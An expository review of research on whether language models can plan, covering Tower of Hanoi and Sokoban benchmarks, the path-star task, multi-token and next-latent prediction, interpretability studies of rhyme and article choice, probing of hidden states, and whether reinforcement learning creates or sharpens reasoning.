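In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved small versions of the puzzle but failed completely on large ones. As the puzzle approached the size at which the models failed, their chains of thought became shorter. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt hardly helped. The researchers saw these results as signs of basic limits on the models' reasoning.

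Within days, Alex Lawsen wrote a reply, listing Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author, which argued that the test had measured the wrong thing. A puzzle with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, and writing them all out exceeds the models' output limits. Some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet the scoring counted them as failures. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, the models wrote one.

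The river-crossing objection is correct, but output limits explain only part of the Hanoi result. At roughly ten tokens a move, a ten-disk puzzle takes about 10,000 tokens. Apple allowed 64,000, yet accuracy had already collapsed by that size of puzzle. Writing a program that solves the puzzle is weak evidence of planning, because many programming textbooks include one.

Sinha and colleagues offer a better explanation. The models began with many correct moves, so they knew the plan but failed to carry it out. This also explains why putting the algorithm in the prompt did not help, since a model given the algorithm doesn't have to find a plan but still has to write just as many moves. By the formula, a model needs 99.93 percent accuracy on each move to have an even chance of getting all 1,023 right.

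In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues solved the puzzle with 20 disks, a sequence of 1,048,575 moves, without error. Their paper, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't write a long chain of thought. For each move, they gave a fresh copy of the model the current position, the previous move and the strategy. No copy saw the full history, so old mistakes couldn't mislead it. The program sampled answers, discarding any that were too long or badly formatted, until one answer led every other by a fixed number of votes, k.

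If a single answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with each other, the winning answer is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If p is 0.99 and the winning answer needs a lead of three votes, the error rate falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in a million. The chance of completing the whole puzzle is still 34 percent, but a lead of four votes raises it to 99 percent. So a modest amount of repetition can offset the exponential fall in the chance of success, provided that the model is usually right and its errors vary from one sample to the next. Voting doesn't help if the model consistently misreads some position, because the wrong answer then wins the vote.

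The result shows that a system built from autoregressive models can get a million steps right. It is only weak evidence about whether models can plan, because people supplied the strategy and divided the task into moves. Few practical plans can be divided so neatly. For example, a dispatcher choosing how to keep a customer can't hand each decision to someone who knows only the current state and a fixed rule.

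### Pushing one box down a corridor

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models on an even simpler puzzle. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The *SokoBench* version is a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box in between. The player only has to keep moving in the same direction until the box reaches the goal, so the only difficulty is getting the number of moves right.

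Researchers tested DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120B on corridors from 5 to 100 squares long, in four orientations, with eight attempts at each. An answer counted only if it matched the correct sequence exactly. Accuracy fell once the solution needed more than about 25 moves. On long corridors, the models failed almost every time and often repeated the same move or line of reasoning until they reached the limit of 32,768 tokens.

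Monti and colleagues suggest that the models have a small chance of miscounting at each square, which would produce LeCun's curve. That fits the general decline, although GPT-5-mini did unexpectedly well at about 50 squares, possibly because it had memorised something similar. Giving GPT-5-mini a conventional planner, much as in LLM-Modulo, helped only modestly. The planner solved the problem it was given, but the model had often described a corridor of the wrong length.

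The abstract of *SokoBench* overstates the result when it calls the decline a sign of "a fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity". A corridor offers no choice between routes, and the planner's failures show that the model had miscounted before any planning began. The vertical corridors, which put each square on a new line, were harder even with the planner, so the way a model reads the map matters too. Twenty-five moves is not a general ceiling either, because other reasoning models have written valid plans of several hundred steps for competition problems.

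### Which assumption fails where

LeCun's formula best fits a model that answers directly, without a chain of thought or a checker. Such a model has little chance to go back and correct a mistake, and Sinha and colleagues' experiment suggests that its mistakes make further mistakes more likely. Even for this kind of model, the error rate varies so much between tokens and tasks that no single value of e describes it.

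A reasoning model can correct mistakes while it is thinking, because it can reject an attempt and start again. But a mistake in the final answer is permanent if the scorer accepts only a perfect list of moves. This is why a reasoning model can easily find the strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and still fail to write down a thousand moves.

An agent that can run tests can recover from any mistake they reveal, as long as it can still change the result. Voting makes each step less likely to go wrong. Neither can undo an irreversible action, such as dropping a parcel in the Seine, so the formula still applies to those actions, with e as the chance that each one is a mistake.

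## Does next-token training teach models to look ahead?

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that teacher forcing can keep a model from ever learning the correct first step, whereas LeCun's formula describes a model that starts correctly and makes mistakes later. They reason that teacher forcing reveals most of the answer during training, so the network can lower its loss without looking ahead.

### A puzzle with one decision

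They designed the path-star task to show this. Several arms of equal length lead away from a central node, and the model has to write out the arm that ends at a given goal. In a small example from Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, the centre is 4 and the goal is 7:

```
4 → 9 → 1  → 3
4 → 8 → 2  → 7
4 → 5 → 10 → 6
```

The prompt lists the nine links in random order, followed by the centre and the goal, and the correct answer is 4, 8, 2, 7. The easy way to find it is to work backwards from the goal. The only link to 7 starts at 2, and the only link to 2 starts at 8, which is next to the centre. The labels change from puzzle to puzzle, so the network has to learn the method instead of memorising routes.

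During training, the network predicts each node with the correct earlier nodes in front of it:

| Correct nodes so far | Node to predict | Links that start at the latest node |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 4 → 9, 4 → 8, 4 → 5 |
| 4, 8 | 2 | 8 → 2 |
| 4, 8, 2 | 7 | 2 → 7 |

Only the first prediction involves a choice. For each later one, the network can find the one link that starts at the latest node and copy the node at its other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat".

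They expect networks to learn such copying quickly, after which the later nodes have almost no loss and so provide almost no training signal. Node 8 still has a loss of ln 3, about 1.1, if the network guesses among the three arms. The network would have to learn the whole backward search from that one token.

This is hard because the search takes several lookups in a row, and a mistake in any of them makes the answer wrong. Suppose each lookup could be any of ten operations, such as "find the node that links to this one", and the search needs four of them. Only one of the 10,000 possible combinations finds the right node. A network with three of the four lookups right still does no better than guessing, so training can't improve it a little at a time. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the arm. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge an exception for networks biased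 toward repeating the same operation at every step. In this example, such a network has only ten possibilities to try.

Malach's theorem about intermediate steps does not apply to this puzzle, because it requires the steps to come before the answer they support, and here the helpful nodes come after the decision.

### What the networks learned

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three networks on 200,000 puzzles of each size. GPT-Mini is a small transformer trained from scratch, GPT-2 Large had already been trained on ordinary text, and Mamba is a recurrent network rather than a transformer. The table shows the percentage of new puzzles each network solved when the arms had five nodes, counting the centre.

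| Training | Network | 2 arms | 5 arms | 10 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | GPT-Mini | 49.8 | 19.1 | 8.1 |
| Standard | GPT-2 Large | 48.9 | 19.4 | 10.3 |
| Standard | Mamba | 48.5 | 20.2 | 9.3 |
| Path reversed | GPT-Mini | 99.7 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Path reversed | GPT-2 Large | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| Path reversed | Mamba | 98.5 | 99.1 | 99.5 |
| Answer hidden | GPT-Mini | 99.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer hidden | GPT-2 Large | 99.9 | 99.0 | 97.8 |
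| Answer hidden | Mamba | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With standard training, all three networks picked an arm more or less at random on new puzzles, although they had learned to answer every training puzzle correctly. They did well when the path was reversed because the answer started at the goal and each node had only one possible predecessor. Next-token prediction can therefore teach these networks to search backward if the text presents the steps in a helpful order.

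To hide the answer, the researchers replaced the revealed nodes with a dummy token, so each network had to predict the whole arm from the prompt alone. GPT-2 Large learned the nodes near the goal first and then worked back to the centre. It must have computed the entire arm before naming the first node, which is real lookahead. But it scored zero on graphs with two arms of 20 nodes each, and the other two networks mostly couldn't learn from this training.

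Two further checks support the explanation. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the networks followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal. When they supplied the correct first node, GPT-Mini completed even arms of 40 nodes with few mistakes, so the failure has little to do with accumulating errors.

Copying does harm because it stops the network from learning from the later nodes. GPT-2 Large also stayed at chance when Bachmann and Nagarajan asked only for the first node, which left nothing to copy, so copying wasn't leading it away from a solution it would otherwise have found.

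Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that something similar happens with novels. Suppose a hero's friend betrays him in chapter two and turns out in chapter ten to have been a double agent. The novelist planned the revelation before writing the betrayal. A model trained to predict chapter ten from the earlier chapters can work out the revelation from the clues, and might never learn that the betrayal was written with the revelation in mind. Such a model would write arbitrary twists and then force an explanation. Bachmann and Nagarajan say it is unclear whether their result carries over to ordinary text.

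### Easier puzzles help with harder ones

Frydenlund confirmed the failure, finding that none of 11 runs succeeded with any number of arms from two to five. All 11 runs succeeded once the prompt put the goal first and listed the links of each arm together and in order. But a network can solve that version by looking a fixed number of places back from the goal, so success on it is only weak evidence of lookahead.

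The later paper *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) has better evidence. In its experiments, the links stay in random order, and several small changes let ordinary teacher forcing succeed on small graphs. One is to use any node on the arm as the goal during training, instead of always the last. Others are mixing arms of different lengths, training on branching trees, and blanking out some of the revealed nodes.

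Frydenlund explains all of these as ways of giving the network easier versions of the problem. If the goal is sometimes 2 instead of 7, the network can learn that 2 comes from 8. It then needs only one more lookup to handle 7. Choosing a random goal leaves the copying shortcut in place, so a network can learn to copy and still learn to search.

Each remedy works less often when there are more arms or the arms are longer. When Frydenlund returned to a set-up close to the original, with a fixed set of training puzzles and the goal after the links, the random-goal method succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs.

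Frydenlund also doubts that the puzzle is about planning. In one experiment, the network had to start by listing the first and last node of every arm in pairs. It learned which nodes were first and which were last but usually couldn't match them up, and only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. Matching them only requires following links, not choosing between routes, so the difficulty seems to lie in putting a shuffled graph back together. The objection is reasonable if the puzzle is meant to test choosing, but many practical plans also depend on connecting facts from different places, such as a caterer's deadline and the date when guests reply.

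The original failure depends on training only on puzzles of one size. Ordinary text contains problems of many sizes. Dispatchers' logs, for example, include deliveries with one stop as well as ten, and a network can learn from the short ones first. Bachmann and Nagarajan showed that next-token training can miss a solution the network could represent, but this seems less likely when the data includes easier cases.

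### Predicting more than the next token

Another way to teach lookahead is to change the objective. In multi-token prediction, the network has several output layers, called heads, that predict different later tokens from the same text. With k heads, the loss at position t is

L = −(1/k) × [ln p1(x_(t+1)) + ln p2(x_(t+2)) + … + ln pk(x_(t+k))],

where pm is the probability that head m gives to the token m places ahead. With one head, this is ordinary next-token prediction. The extra heads are only for training, and the model still writes one token at a time with the first.

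In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), Huang, Zhou and colleagues tested this method on graphs with two arms of five nodes, the smallest size in Bachmann and Nagarajan's tests. A network with 16 million parameters and one prediction head stayed at 50 percent accuracy however many puzzles it was trained on. With a second prediction head, it reached 100 percent after half a million puzzles.

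Huang and colleagues also worked out why predicting one extra token helps so much. In a shorter puzzle, the arms are 4 → 8 → 7 and 4 → 5 → 6, and the goal is 7. The second head has to predict the node two places ahead, which is 7. The prompt already gives that node as the goal, so the network's first layer can learn to look it up. The second layer then needs only the link that ends in 7 to find 8. With next-token prediction alone, both layers have to be right before the loss falls, whereas the second head trains the first layer separately. The researchers proved this for a simplified two-layer transformer and saw the same pattern in an eight-layer transformer on puzzles with five arms of five nodes.

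The second head helps in more ways than by making copying less useful. Huang and colleagues built a tree that branches at every node, so the previous node never determines the next one. On this tree, next-token training learned something and improved with more data and larger networks, but multi-token training still did better in most settings.

The gains on other problems vary widely. On 3-SAT, accuracy rose from 10.4 percent with one head to 28.2 percent with two and 87.5 percent with seven. On Countdown, where the task is to combine given numbers to reach a target, seven heads raised accuracy only from 60.3 to 64.9 percent. Predicting more tokens evidently helps most when a later part of the answer is easy to find and can be used to work backward to the beginning.

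This can also take forms other than predicting later tokens. Frydenlund had the network rank all the remaining nodes of the arm in order, which worked better than treating them as an unordered set.

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, have the model predict its own next internal state. A transformer's hidden state is the list of numbers from which it computes the next token's probabilities. During training, a small second network receives the current hidden state and the next token and tries to predict the hidden state that follows. The total loss is

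L = L_token + λ1 × L_state + λ2 × L_output.

L_token is the usual next-token loss, and L_state measures how far the predicted hidden state is from the real one. L_output measures how much the token probabilities from the two states differ, and λ1 and λ2 set the weights of the added terms. This method resembles LeCun's JEPA, with tokens as the actions, and like JEPA it needs a precaution against collapse.

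Because the second network can't look back at the prompt, the hidden state has to carry whatever is needed to predict the rest. Teoh and colleagues prove that if both kinds of prediction are perfect, the hidden state contains everything from the past needed to predict the future. Ordinary next-token training doesn't guarantee this, since a transformer can look up any earlier token when it needs it. Teoh and colleagues also report better planning than with next-token training. But their theorem assumes a network that already predicts every next token correctly, so it can't explain how a network learns to find a difficult first node.

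Diffusion language models also change how text is generated. They fill in or revise many positions over several passes, so they could settle the end of an arm before the beginning. Bachmann and Nagarajan list them among the alternatives to next-token prediction. The experiments with hidden answers and reversed paths give some reason to expect an advantage on puzzles like this one, where the end is easier to find than the beginning, but less reason to expect one on problems where neither end is easy.

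### Planning a rhyme

All these networks are tiny by current standards, and most learned only graphs. The best-known evidence of lookahead in a large model comes from poetry. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes this experiment and builds on it. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

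The Anthropic researchers found a feature, a pattern of network activity associated with a particular concept, that represented "rabbit" before the model wrote the word. When they altered such features, the model ended the line with a different word and also changed the words leading up to it.

The second change is important. Researchers had already trained small programs, called probes, to read upcoming words from a model's activations. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could do the same with a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which involves no planning. They therefore require two things of an internal representation before they call it latent planning:

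1. It causes the model to write a particular word or idea at least two tokens later. They call this forward planning.
2. It causes the model to choose earlier words that prepare for that word or idea. They call this backward planning.

In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it has read "Texas", and removing that representation may stop the model from writing "Austin". This meets the first condition but probably fails the second, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called.

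### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for both conditions in Alibaba's Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. The simplest test used prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", so the model can't choose reliably between "a" and "an" unless it has already selected the noun.

Every model did well when the answer was "a", the more common article. Only the 14-billion-parameter model also got more than 80 percent of the "an" cases right, and the two smallest always wrote "a". Larger models were also better at choosing between "is" and "are". The smaller models could calculate how many dogs remain after four of five have left, but they wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

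The researchers found features for words such as "accountant" that were active before the article. Switching them off made the correct "an" less likely. Strengthening them fivefold corrected many mistakes, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which suggests those models had the beginnings of the mechanism. Neither intervention had much effect when the right article was "a".

The noun "accountant" normally affects the choice of "an" through separate features for choosing an article. When Hanna and Ameisen held the other features fixed, so that the noun could affect the article only directly, the effect became much weaker. This is evidence against the idea that the two words are so close in the network that activating one activates the other. The model might instead treat "an accountant" as a single long word, but that is less plausible for "is 1 dog", where the verb also has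 to match a number that comes after it.

### Longer plans in the same models

Hanna and Ameisen tested planning over a whole line by giving models the opening lines of 985 couplets to complete. The 14-billion-parameter model found a perfect rhyme about 60 percent of the time, but it mostly wrote the second line without preparing for its last word. Near the end, it retrieved the rhyme sound from the first line and picked a word to match.

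The researchers then replaced the features for one rhyme sound with those for another. The 14-billion-parameter model switched to the new rhyme in about 40 percent of cases, so these features influenced the last word. The rest of the line changed too, but not in a way that prepared for the new ending. When given the altered line without its last word, the model was no more likely to end it with the new rhyme than it was to end the original line that way. The model therefore met the condition for forward planning but not the one for backward planning.

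The models showed some signs of planning ahead in short phrases. Some features for "night" seemed to help the model write the whole phrase "in the night", not just its last word. When the researchers activated features like this in ordinary stories, larger models more often wrote a phrase that suited the word. This was still uncommon, and planning several tokens ahead remained rare even in the 14-billion-parameter model.

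Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore seems to do something that these Qwen-3 models rarely do. The difference could come from size or training, and comparing two model families isn't enough to determine which. Most of these experiments also used models that were trained further after next-token prediction, so they can't show how much a base model would plan.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn and that networks learn it only after exhausting easier ways to reduce their loss. They also think Bachmann and Nagarajan may have found part of the reason. A model that wrongly predicts "a" during training still receives the correct "an" from the text before it has to predict "accountant", so failing to prepare for "accountant" causes an error on only one token. If the model learned from its own sentences, it would have to continue from "a". Reinforcement learning may therefore have an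 advantage, though these experiments didn't test it.

### What hidden states predict

Other studies measure how much of a later answer researchers can read from a model's hidden states. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on chains of thought from 12 kinds of task, including mathematics, general knowledge and logic puzzles. They used the reasoning model Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on the tasks with reinforcement learning.

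One task was to say whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. The whole list is in the prompt, so the model could in principle compute the answer from the start. But with one digit still to count, the probe for the smaller model gave the right answer a probability of only 0.51, about chance. After the last digit, the probability rose to 0.97. On general-knowledge questions, the probes could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of the chain of thought, but less accurately than the model did when it answered without reasoning. Xu, Yu and colleagues interpret these early predictions as reflecting a rough impression, not the result of a hidden chain of reasoning.

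The probes also predicted the reasoning itself only a short distance ahead. In the smaller model, the correct token was among the probe's top five predictions more than half the time for the next two tokens, and less often after that. Early hidden states predicted the length of the reasoning poorly. The apparent exceptions were tasks in which that length depends on the length of the question, which is already in the model's input.

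This is good evidence that the models do the calculation as they write. It is weaker evidence about planning, because someone can plan a calculation without knowing its result. A dispatcher may decide to add up the parcels' weights, compare the total with the truck's limit and then choose a vehicle, before knowing which vehicle it will be. A probe's failure also doesn't prove that the information is absent, since the network might store it in a form the probe can't detect.

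Yan and colleagues think models look short-sighted at first because people's prompts are unlike the text that models write. They asked two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to guess the heights of 60 random British adults, one after another. Early in the list, the models' hidden states were poor predictors of guesses several tokens ahead. Later in the list, the hidden states accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation in Llama's guesses and almost all of it in Qwen's.

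In a second experiment, the models continued a list of 64 random numbers. When the true average was 0, Llama's first number averaged −9.6, compared with −2.7 when it continued a list of its own numbers. Yan and colleagues describe these poor starts as false first steps, which the model corrects as it writes more.

The correction is clearest in Llama, and Qwen's first numbers improved too little to rule out chance. The result for heights also has a simpler possible explanation. The models always chose their most likely token, so a list could settle into a regular pattern that is easy to predict without any plan. Hanna and Ameisen raise the same objection with their model that counts in twos.

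### How many steps fit in one forward pass?

The path-star task avoids some of these problems because naming the right first node requires information from the far end of the arm. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) used this task to measure how far models can look ahead when they must name the first node immediately, without writing anything down first. Each link in the arm counted as one step. The table shows the longest arms on which each model did better than guessing.

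| Model | Preparation | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-4o | fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 version | examples in the prompt | 7 |

These scores are generous because a model got credit for a length if it clearly beat guessing for at least one of the five numbers of arms tested, even if it was often wrong. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 managed five steps, one more than GPT-4o.

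The small transformer's success on three-link arms doesn't contradict Bachmann and Nagarajan's results, because the shortest arms they tested had four links, and the small transformer also failed at that length. Scale helped more with the number of arms than with their length. Qwen2.5-7B solved graphs with ten three-link arms, which the small transformer couldn't, but it also failed to learn four-link arms.

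Part of the limit comes from training rather than the network. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis fine-tuned models directly on puzzles of six, seven or eight steps, and none rose above chance. Yet models that had learned five-step puzzles could do better than chance on puzzles of up to eight steps. Xu and colleagues also cite work by Saparov and colleagues in which small transformers learned searches of at least 15 steps from a mixture of easy and hard graphs, which resembles Frydenlund's remedy of mixing lengths. A network may therefore be able to carry out a search that it would never learn from hard examples alone.

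When the fine-tuned models failed on longer arms, they often named a node on the correct arm that was too far from the centre. These mistakes made up 95 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's errors. The model apparently worked backwards from the goal but ran out of steps before it reached the centre.

As with the lists of parcel swaps, better training can't remove the limit on what a transformer can do without writing out its steps. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) gives a similar proof for following a chain of links, which even a single-layer transformer can do if it writes out each link.

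Writing out the path made an equally large difference in practice. When Xu, Jettkant and Ruis taught models to write the path backwards before answering, the models solved 20-step puzzles, the longest in the study, after only 20 training updates. By gradually removing the written steps during training, the researchers also got the small transformer to solve six-step puzzles with two arms, twice its previous limit, without writing out the path. This method worked less well on more complicated graphs.

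Xu, Jettkant and Ruis see this as encouraging for safety, because people can read a long plan if the model has to write it out. But their graphs have no familiar patterns for a model to exploit, while real plans often do. A model trained on thousands of delivery logs can begin with "load" without working back from London.

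## Does reinforcement learning create planning ability?

Unlike teacher forcing, reinforcement learning makes the model continue from its own words, and the reward depends on whether the whole answer works. Reasoning models trained this way plan much better than earlier models, but researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gave them this ability or made them reliable at planning they could already do occasionally.

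### Training on whole answers

One round of training on checkable rewards works like this:

1. The model writes several complete answers to the same question.
2. A verifier scores each one, for example 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else.
3. The training program compares each score with the group's average.
4. The optimiser raises the probability of every token in the better answers and lowers it in the worse ones.

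*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its first reasoning models, gives the formula for a widely used version, GRPO. Answer i, with reward r_i, gets the advantage

A_i = (r_i − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Leaving out terms that limit how far the model can change, the optimiser then moves the parameters in the direction

average over answers i of A_i × [∇ ln P(y1 | x) + ∇ ln P(y2 | x, y1) + …],

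where x is the question, y1 and y2 are the first tokens of answer i, and ∇ ln P is the change in parameters that most increases a token's log-probability. This expression is the policy gradient. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

This training would be the same as ordinary next-token training if it used human-written text instead of the model's answers and set every advantage to 1. With reinforcement learning, the model still generates one token at a time, but the objective is the expected reward of the whole answer.

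Suppose a model working on the delivery problem starts with "drive", writes that the truck is empty, starts again and finishes with a valid plan. The answer gets the full reward, so training makes this kind of correction more likely. But the method is crude because it gives every token in a successful answer the same advantage, including tokens in useless detours.

### Backtracking in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

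DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a base model without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The reward depended only on the correctness of the final answer and its format. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers.

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition with numerical answers, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and explored other approaches. At one stage it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often. In one example from that stage, the model stops partway through solving an equation and re-evaluates its work step by step.

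DeepSeek didn't program this behaviour, and reinforcement learning probably developed it from what the base model had already learned. The base model's training data included a lot of mathematics and code with written reasoning, as well as web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says this exposure lets the base model generate plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning can then pick out and improve the good ones.

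### What 256 attempts can show

If a base model can already solve a problem occasionally, asking it often enough should reveal this. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this idea to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. Their measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

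pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has about a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, a measure called pass@256. If reinforcement learning raises the model's success rate to 90 percent, someone who asks once will see what looks like a new ability, but pass@256 will have risen only from 92 to almost 100 percent.

Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt, but that the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In one training run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts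 fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning methods make models better at finding solutions they could already produce, and often reduce the range of problems they can solve.

Lucky guesses seem to explain little of the base models' success. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems. The base model had solved 25 of these problems and gave valid reasoning at least once for 24 of them. The trained model had also solved 25, with valid reasoning for 23.

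In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) traced most of the improvement to a small share of tokens. Reinforcement learning had raised a small model's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10 to 19.3 percent. The researchers had the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's top-ranked token wherever it differed from the base model's. This replaced only about 4 percent of the tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4 percent. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model does, was alone enough to raise accuracy to 13.2 percent.

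The base model could evidently carry out most of the steps but chose poorly at a few important points. Choosing well at those points is a large part of planning, so changing 4 percent of the tokens can be important. Zhang and colleagues also used a separate sampling method to make the base model more confident in its existing preferences. They found no consistent gain on AIME, so added confidence doesn't explain the improvement.

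Also, a high pass@256 score helps in practice only if someone can recognise the right answer among the 256 samples. A dispatcher with a reliable checker could use a model that is right 1 percent of the time, but without a checker would need a model that is right 90 percent of the time. If a plan requires solving ten such problems in a row, with no check along the way, the 1 percent model succeeds about once in 10^20 attempts and the 90 percent model about 35 percent of the time. Making existing skills reliable can therefore let a model complete plans that the base model would not produce in any practical number of samples.

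### Longer training and problems with a score of zero

Some researchers reply that longer training can do more. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that prolonged training in a study called ProRL expanded what a model could solve on puzzles that its base model did poorly on. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a run that seemed to have levelled off until another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30 to 41 percent. But the same study also supports Yue and colleagues. It examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning, and found that the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts.

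*Ring-Zero* (2026) reports both effects in a trillion-parameter model. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while accuracy on a single attempt kept improving. The early rise shows that training helped the model solve more problems within 1,024 attempts, but the base model may already have had a small chance of solving them. If it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, its pass@1024 on that problem is about 10 percent, and raising the success rate to 1 percent would bring that to almost 100 percent.

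Sun and colleagues ran a stricter test using puzzles based on the game Manufactoria, in which a program must sort robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. They invented a programming language for the puzzles so that the model couldn't have seen solutions in its training data. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. That puts its average success rate below about 1 in 4,000, with 95 percent confidence.

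Ordinary pass-or-fail training failed because when every answer fails, every advantage is zero and the model has nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore began by giving partial credit for each test case a program passed. Partial credit alone soon stopped helping, but it produced a few complete solutions, and the researchers then switched to rewarding only those. For about 450 steps the model solved fewer than 1 percent of the problems, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100 percent.

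This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a working strategy that would be practically impossible to find by sampling from the starting model. But the training needed a signal that rewarded progress. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports that four methods, including two designed to give credit for intermediate steps, failed on a path-finding task that the base model never solved. The same methods worked on a version that the base model solved about 20 percent of the time. Credit for intermediate steps doesn't help if the program estimates it from whether attempts eventually succeed and none do.

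Reinforcement learning may fail even when a model sometimes succeeds. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a small model produced the desired behaviour about 0.5 percent of the time. Training that rewarded only complete success failed, but more detailed rewards raised the rate to nearly 50 percent.

### Combining old skills

A new plan may consist entirely of familiar steps. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using functions that transform strings of letters. They first taught a model each function separately, then used reinforcement learning to train it on problems that applied two functions in succession. Its success rate on problems with three functions, which the training hadn't included, rose from almost zero to 30 percent, and its success rate on problems with four reached 15 percent. Next-token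 training on the same data didn't produce this ability. Yuan and colleagues argue that Yue's result holds only for tasks on which the base model already does well.

*OMEGA* (2025) seems to contradict this. After reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills, models often scored above 69 percent on each skill but usually failed when a problem needed both. The results probably differ because this training rewarded only the separate skills. Yuan and colleagues also found that such training didn't teach the model to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that training on single operations barely helped with chains of operations, while training on chains improved both. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that the model also has to know the separate skills before it can learn to combine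 them.

This suggests that if a dispatcher's model can already load and drive, rewarding complete deliveries would be more useful than rewarding good loading and good driving separately.

In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) tested the same question with pretraining data they knew completely. Their network learned simple rules for rewriting symbols during pretraining, then received a reward only for correct final answers. It then learned to solve new problems that the pretrained network rarely solved even with far more attempts. This is better evidence against the view that reinforcement learning only sharpens abilities a model already has than results from commercial models, whose training data may already contain the strategy.

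But combining familiar steps differs from discovering a new way to search. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught copies of a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forward from the start, backward from the result, or both ways. Some puzzles were easier to solve forward and others backward. After reinforcement learning on longer puzzles, the forward-only copy levelled off at about 60 percent and the backward-only copy at about 50 percent. The copy taught both methods learned which to use and exceeded 95 percent. The researchers saw no new strategy emerge in any copy.

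Sun and colleagues also found that their trained models did worst on problems that required an unconventional strategy. Both studies used small models and short training runs by industry standards, so they don't prove that reinforcement learning can't produce such a strategy.

### Why reward can succeed where prediction fails

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis and colleagues explain mathematically why a short period of reward training can have a large effect. Their task is to judge whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones. A share p of the training texts include the running result after each bit, and the rest contain only the answer.

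The network learns the long calculation quickly but can only guess when it answers directly. After pretraining, it writes a long, correct answer with probability p and a short guess with probability 1 − p, and half the guesses are right. Now suppose that each round of reinforcement learning keeps only the correct answers and trains on them. All the long answers survive but only half the short ones do, so the new share of long answers is

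p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p).

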